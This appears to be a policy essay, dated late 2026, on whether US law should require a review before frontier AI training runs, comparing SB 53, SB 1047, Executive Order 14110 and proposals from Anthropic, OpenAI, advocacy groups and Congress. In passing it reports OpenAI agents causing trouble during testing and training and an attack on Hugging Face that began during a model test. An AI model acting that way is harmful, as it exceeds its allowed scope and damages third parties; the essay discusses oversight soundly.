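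Most large American developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act, though Meta refused. Signatories must have a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and must report on a model's risks before they put it on the market. They also promise to continue developing a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable. That promise covers training, but each company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

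California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models that take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. The framework covers the whole company, so a developer that already has one can start another training run without filing or writing anything new.

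SB 53 could still make a voluntary hold point enforceable. If a company promises in its published framework that no training run will begin without a safety case, and then starts a run without one, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company can leave that promise out. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. He takes this as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the law and another "for real".

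New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its June 2026 proposal for federal law, notes that California and New York both require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models' abilities and risks. AEI describes the Illinois law, SB 315, in similar terms. None of the three laws appears to require state approval or a new filing before an individual training run.

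Federal arrangements are voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a process through which developers may share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

### Two earlier American attempts

For a little over a year, the federal government required reports about training under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies had to report any planned or ongoing training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, describe how they protected the training process and the weights, and share the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, covering activities planned for the next six months.

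Officials would have known about a training run before it began, though the order didn't let them stop it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished its rule. A new president can revoke a predecessor's order on the first day in office, which is a good reason to put the duty in a statute.

California's SB 1047 would have gone further. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the planned tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer also had to make senior staff responsible for compliance and send a copy of the protocol to the state's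 attorney general.

The bill did not require anyone to approve the protocol, so no official could have held up training by withholding approval. But a developer would have needed a written protocol before it could lawfully start training, and no American legislature has since passed a bill that comes as close to a pre-construction review.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a rule based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the requirement to publish a framework but dropped the duties tied to the start of training.

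Newsom was right that size is a crude guide to danger, but a law that applies before training has few better triggers available.

### Proposals, from notice to a ban

#### Telling the government first

The lightest proposal is to tell someone about a run in advance. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess risks "before and during training", where appropriate, and to share information with their governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, worked out what they could share before a frontier run:

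- when training will begin and end
- how much computation it will use
- what the pretraining data contains, such as biological sequences, and how the company keeps out data that someone has tampered with
- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will monitor abilities and risks during the run
- where the computers are, who owns them, how powerful they are and where their electricity comes from
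- what physical, personnel and cyber security the company has
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

A government could check these items against each other. Suppose a company declares a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on computers that can do 10²⁵ FLOP a day. The run should take about 20 days. If the company says it needs the computers for 100 days, officials have a reason to ask what the other 80 are for.

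Notice also gives outside testers time to prepare and lets the public compare what a company promised with what it did. But Belfield's scheme gives nobody the power to prevent a training run from starting, even if a government learns that the run's security is weak.

#### Checking the finished model

Most proposals put the check after training. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asks for evaluation before release. Anthropic's framework from the same month would let the government block or deter the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with fines based on worldwide revenue. The framework covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

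In October, Anthropic's lobbyists promoted a draft bill with a narrower power. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* cites Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, who objected that the draft would have stopped the government from blocking a dangerous model unless it posed imminent catastrophic harm. That test could hardly ever be met before training, because a model that doesn't exist yet poses no imminent harm.

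*The Frontier Scenario*, by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a fictional account of how the group's August 2026 blueprint would work. An invented company, Unicorn AI, files a safety framework within 60 days of coming under the law and names its chief safety officer as accountable for it. Ten to twelve federal examiners move into its offices. Unicorn must give 45 days' notice before it uses a new model internally, and a separate federal team then has 30 days to test the model without its safeguards. Unicorn may go ahead if the team finds nothing.

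In the story, the federal testers find that the model is better at hacking than Unicorn thought. Unicorn delays internal use, improves its safeguards and reruns its tests. The blueprint deliberately does not require a license for training runs. Testing before internal use would come earlier than a check at release, but it might still have missed the July attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test. The resident examiners could have asked about that test in advance, though nothing in the story requires Unicorn to get their permission before running a test.

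Two members of Congress introduced a bill in response to that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its system after a serious incident. The bill covers only systems that outsiders can use, that cost more than $100 million to train, and that earned a company at least $500 million the year before. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so it seems to leave out the kind of event that prompted it. No model in training could meet the revenue test.

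The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Its first version would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on those subjects, which might block a state law requiring developers to publish a hazard review before training. In November Trahan outlined a version that would let states keep stronger rules, but she hasn't published a new text.

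Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies rather than individual models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. Its executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, which gives them a stronger reason to check what they sign than most AI proposals do. However, a chartered company could start any number of training runs, and high-risk systems would need federal approval only before release.

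#### Stopping a run

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development as both infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down. The essay, which Anthropic's chief executive published on 30 November, proposes five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out roughly as follows:

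1. Developers must assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test and audit models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its release, internal use or training.
3. Independent evaluators must have access close to an employee's.
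4. A company must wait about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones. An agency can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can block training or deployment when a model reaches a certain level of ability without matching safety and security.

A developer would therefore have to write about hazards before training, as under SB 1047, and officials could also stop the run. This is still weaker than a construction permit. A reactor project has to wait if the NRC is short of staff, but under Amodei's plan the run seems to go ahead unless officials object, so an understaffed agency would let it through.

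The limit tied to ability would work mainly as a stop in the middle of training, once there is a model to test.

A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a similar idea (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). OpenAI wants limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of ability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people can still tell what the model is doing (monitorability).

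OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 8 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely options. A rule might, for example, let any developer train a model until its perplexity fell to 6, then require proof of monitorability before the run continued.

Measuring perplexity has one clear advantage over a compute threshold. If a company finds a more efficient training method, it can build a stronger model without using more computation, but the model's perplexity will still show the improvement. Perplexity is much less useful for reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would partly address this by using other tests as well. It doesn't specify who would judge the safeguards,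 or whether the standards should be law.

#### Banning the goal

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strongest of these measures, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need approval before deployment. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

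The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* quotes a summary with a wider definition, which covers systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The wider definition might cover existing models, since some people would argue that they already match people at a broad range of tasks.

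Both definitions depend on what a system can do, so a developer might not learn that it had broken the ban until it tested the finished model. The temporary pause is easier to enforce because it applies to the work itself.

The proposals also differ in what happens when the authority does nothing:

| Proposal | Earliest check | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Notice before training | Training goes ahead |
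| Anthropic, June framework | Tests, with a power to block deployment | Deployment goes ahead |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Evaluation before internal use | Internal use may begin after 30 days |
| Amodei | Risk assessment before training | Training seems to go ahead |
| OpenAI | Proof of safeguards at each threshold | Unclear |
| Sanders and Casar | Pause on advanced development | Development stays paused |

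### Congress in December 2026

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the November midterms, Democrats won control of both chambers from January, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The roundup also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

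House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill that Obernolte co-wrote before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, and give it $100 million a year. Ted Lieu wants his shutdown bill passed in the same few weeks and is drafting another on testing, auditing and disclosure.

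Democrats haven't settled how they will organise their work on AI. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee, but the Republican Ted Cruz thinks that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Cruz does hope the parties can agree on catastrophic risk.

Supporters would probably need to override a veto. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may respond coolly. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over as many as 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Most Senate bills also need 60 votes to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. A bill that requires notice or testing has a much better chance of winning these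 votes than one that lets officials stop a training run.

### Whether the law should hold up training

OpenAI's agents caused trouble during testing and training, so a check at release comes too late for some hazards. That is a good reason for strong barriers, but it supports a legally required hold point only if companies won't wait long enough without a law and officials can judge a plan well enough to justify the delay.

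Companies have a strong incentive not to wait. OpenAI complains that it paused work in September "at a real competitive cost" and has to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A voluntary agreement doesn't solve this. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that one company backing out of its commitments is enough to endanger the public. A legal hold point would make every covered company wait, so careful companies would lose less by waiting.

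#### Companies in China

American law wouldn't make Chinese developers wait. Trump has argued for lighter rules because of the risk that China will catch up. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), published on the conservative site Hot Air, argues that slowing frontier AI development is impossible while China is so close, and points to a Chinese model that scored almost as well as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index.

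Amodei answers that the United States should slow China too, by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment and cutting off remote access from China to data centres. Hot Air replies that Chinese companies will find other sources of computing power. Both could be partly right, since a country can get round export controls and still lose time doing it.

How far a hold point would set back an American company depends on how long each review takes. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) gives Amodei's estimate that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is nine months and a company starts two frontier runs a year. If each review delays a run by one month, the company loses two months a year and uses up its lead in four and a half years. With three-month reviews, the lead lasts only 18 months. These figures overstate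 the loss because they assume that the company does nothing useful while it waits and that Chinese developers learn nothing from American models.

A review could also protect the American lead. A rival that steals a frontier model's weights catches up at once, however quickly the American company trained the model. Amodei wants auditors to simulate cyberattacks to test how well developers guard their weights. This test is most useful before training, when there are no weights to steal yet. Foreign competition is therefore a weak argument against a short security review, though it is a good reason to avoid long reviews.

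#### Runs that nobody reports

A hold point does not work if a company can train in secret. Domestically, the largest runs are difficult to keep secret because the data centres are hard to hide and many employees could talk. Belfield's cross-checks would also help, but inspectors would still need access to computer records to catch a company that disguised a large run as something else.

Only an agreement between governments could fully cover training runs abroad. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. They make verification a key part of the plan because the two countries don't trust each other. The Sanders-Casar bill would also make such agreements a goal of American policy. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to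 such limits, so an American law would have to work without them for now.

#### Who gains from the rules

Large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams more easily than small ones, and may help write the rules. Hot Air argues that Amodei's plan would reserve the market for a few American companies, and that the field of AI safety auditors is too close to Anthropic to be independent. The site also objects that sample legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It puts today's frontier at about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much.

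The threshold is out of date if the law uses it alone. Anthropic's June framework combined it with the tests for revenue and research spending, which would exempt most small companies. Congress could also address the complaint about auditors by having the government choose and pay them.

A newcomer that has raised enough money for its first frontier run faces a more serious problem. It has no earlier model to test and no record of past runs, so it would find it harder than OpenAI to support a forecast. If reviewers demand the same evidence from everyone, they will favour established companies. They could instead ask a newcomer for stronger barriers and more frequent tests, which it can arrange without a track record.

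#### Officials who can't judge the plan

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, because officials would hold great power and nobody would control them. The regulator could also have too little money to use that power. Obernolte's bill would give CAISI $100 million a year to monitor the whole industry, which is what the cheapest training run covered by Lieu's shutdown bill costs.

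thezvi supports compulsory risk assessments, but doesn't know how a law could define one that a company determined to do so couldn't game. A similar problem ruined the Nimrod safety case. Evaluators inside the company would help, because they could compare the assessment with what the training team was actually doing.

Officials could also abuse a hold point or be slow. Americans for Responsible Innovation would address this by giving evaluators 30 days, which they could extend only for cause and in writing. A deadline protects the company, but if the law lets training proceed once the deadline passes, the company has a reason to submit thousands of pages on the first day so that evaluators can't finish in time. It would be safer to start the review period only when the agency has accepted the application as complete, as the NRC does.

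#### Trade secrets

A company might reasonably worry that competitors will learn its plans. They could infer its costs and release dates from the length of a training run and the amount of computation, and a detailed account of its security could help a thief. Belfield proposes that companies publish some facts and give the rest only to trusted bodies, such as their own governments. For example, a company could say publicly that its security is adequate and tell officials privately which protections it uses.

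Belfield also argues that the paperwork would be a small burden compared with the huge expense of a training run, since the company already knows where, when and how it will train. This is persuasive for notice, but less so for a full hazard analysis, which many developers don't yet do. Belfield doesn't claim that his argument covers one.

The public can't tell whether officials did a confidential review well. Regulators could publish the decision, the names of the people responsible and a summary of the unresolved hazards without revealing the training method.

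#### Rules that go out of date

In June, Amodei worried that the first AI laws were already at least a year behind the technology. A statute that lists specific tests could become obsolete before courts interpret it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, suggested that policymakers encourage companies to revise their risk management quickly, even if early versions aren't rigorous. It also suggested that critics ask whether companies eventually resolve the questions they leave open.

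Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the regulator update minimum standards from time to time and that companies then have 60 days to revise their frameworks. Congress could design a hold point in a similar way. The statute would set the lasting requirements, which are the duty to write an assessment, the need for a named person and the power to refuse, while an agency would update the thresholds and tests. This makes the law last longer but gives the agency more discretion, so it works only if the agency has people who understand the models.

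### Critics who find the proposals too weak

Other critics think Amodei's principles would not remove the main danger. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety group CivAI, says nothing in them would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, and that the waiting periods are too short.

If AI systems become so good at research that a company can develop a new model in 10 days, and each model then helps build the next, the company could produce about 36 generations a year without a waiting period. With a 60-day wait, each cycle would take 70 days, so the company could produce about five. With a 90-day wait, it could produce three or four. The rule would therefore greatly slow such an extreme acceleration, but it would still allow several new generations a year, which may be more than people can study properly. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait, so the rule's effect would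 depend heavily on whether officials were willing to use that power while companies were warning them about China.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, make the deeper objection that regulating one model at a time will fail because nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model will pose. They think companies could then carry on as before, but with official approval. The record of forecasts made before training supports much of this. But reviewers don't need a forecast to check a developer's security or who has the authority to stop a training run. A hold point is more defensible as a check on these things than as a certificate that the future model will be safe.

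Westover and Sheffield are right that such a certificate could do harm by reassuring people too much. Officials could make clear, as the NRC does with its construction permits, that a training permit is not an approval of the design's safety.

Casar wants a ban because he doesn't think slowing down is enough. A ban doesn't depend on reviewers spotting the dangers in each plan, which is an advantage if Westover and Sheffield are right. But officials would still have to decide which projects are forbidden, and once the new department had written its rules, the ban would end and they would again have to judge individual models. Sanders and Casar's proposal would give them more time to learn how, but it would delay whatever benefits the models would have brought.

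thezvi is also unconvinced by Amodei's belief that companies can build AI safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would realise this in time. A hold point in law would help only if someone outside Anthropic could make that judgement.

Bullock likes most of Amodei's principles but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He notes that the October draft, the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted, did none of the things the essay recommends. Amodei has since said he intends to make such legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to take a public position on it.
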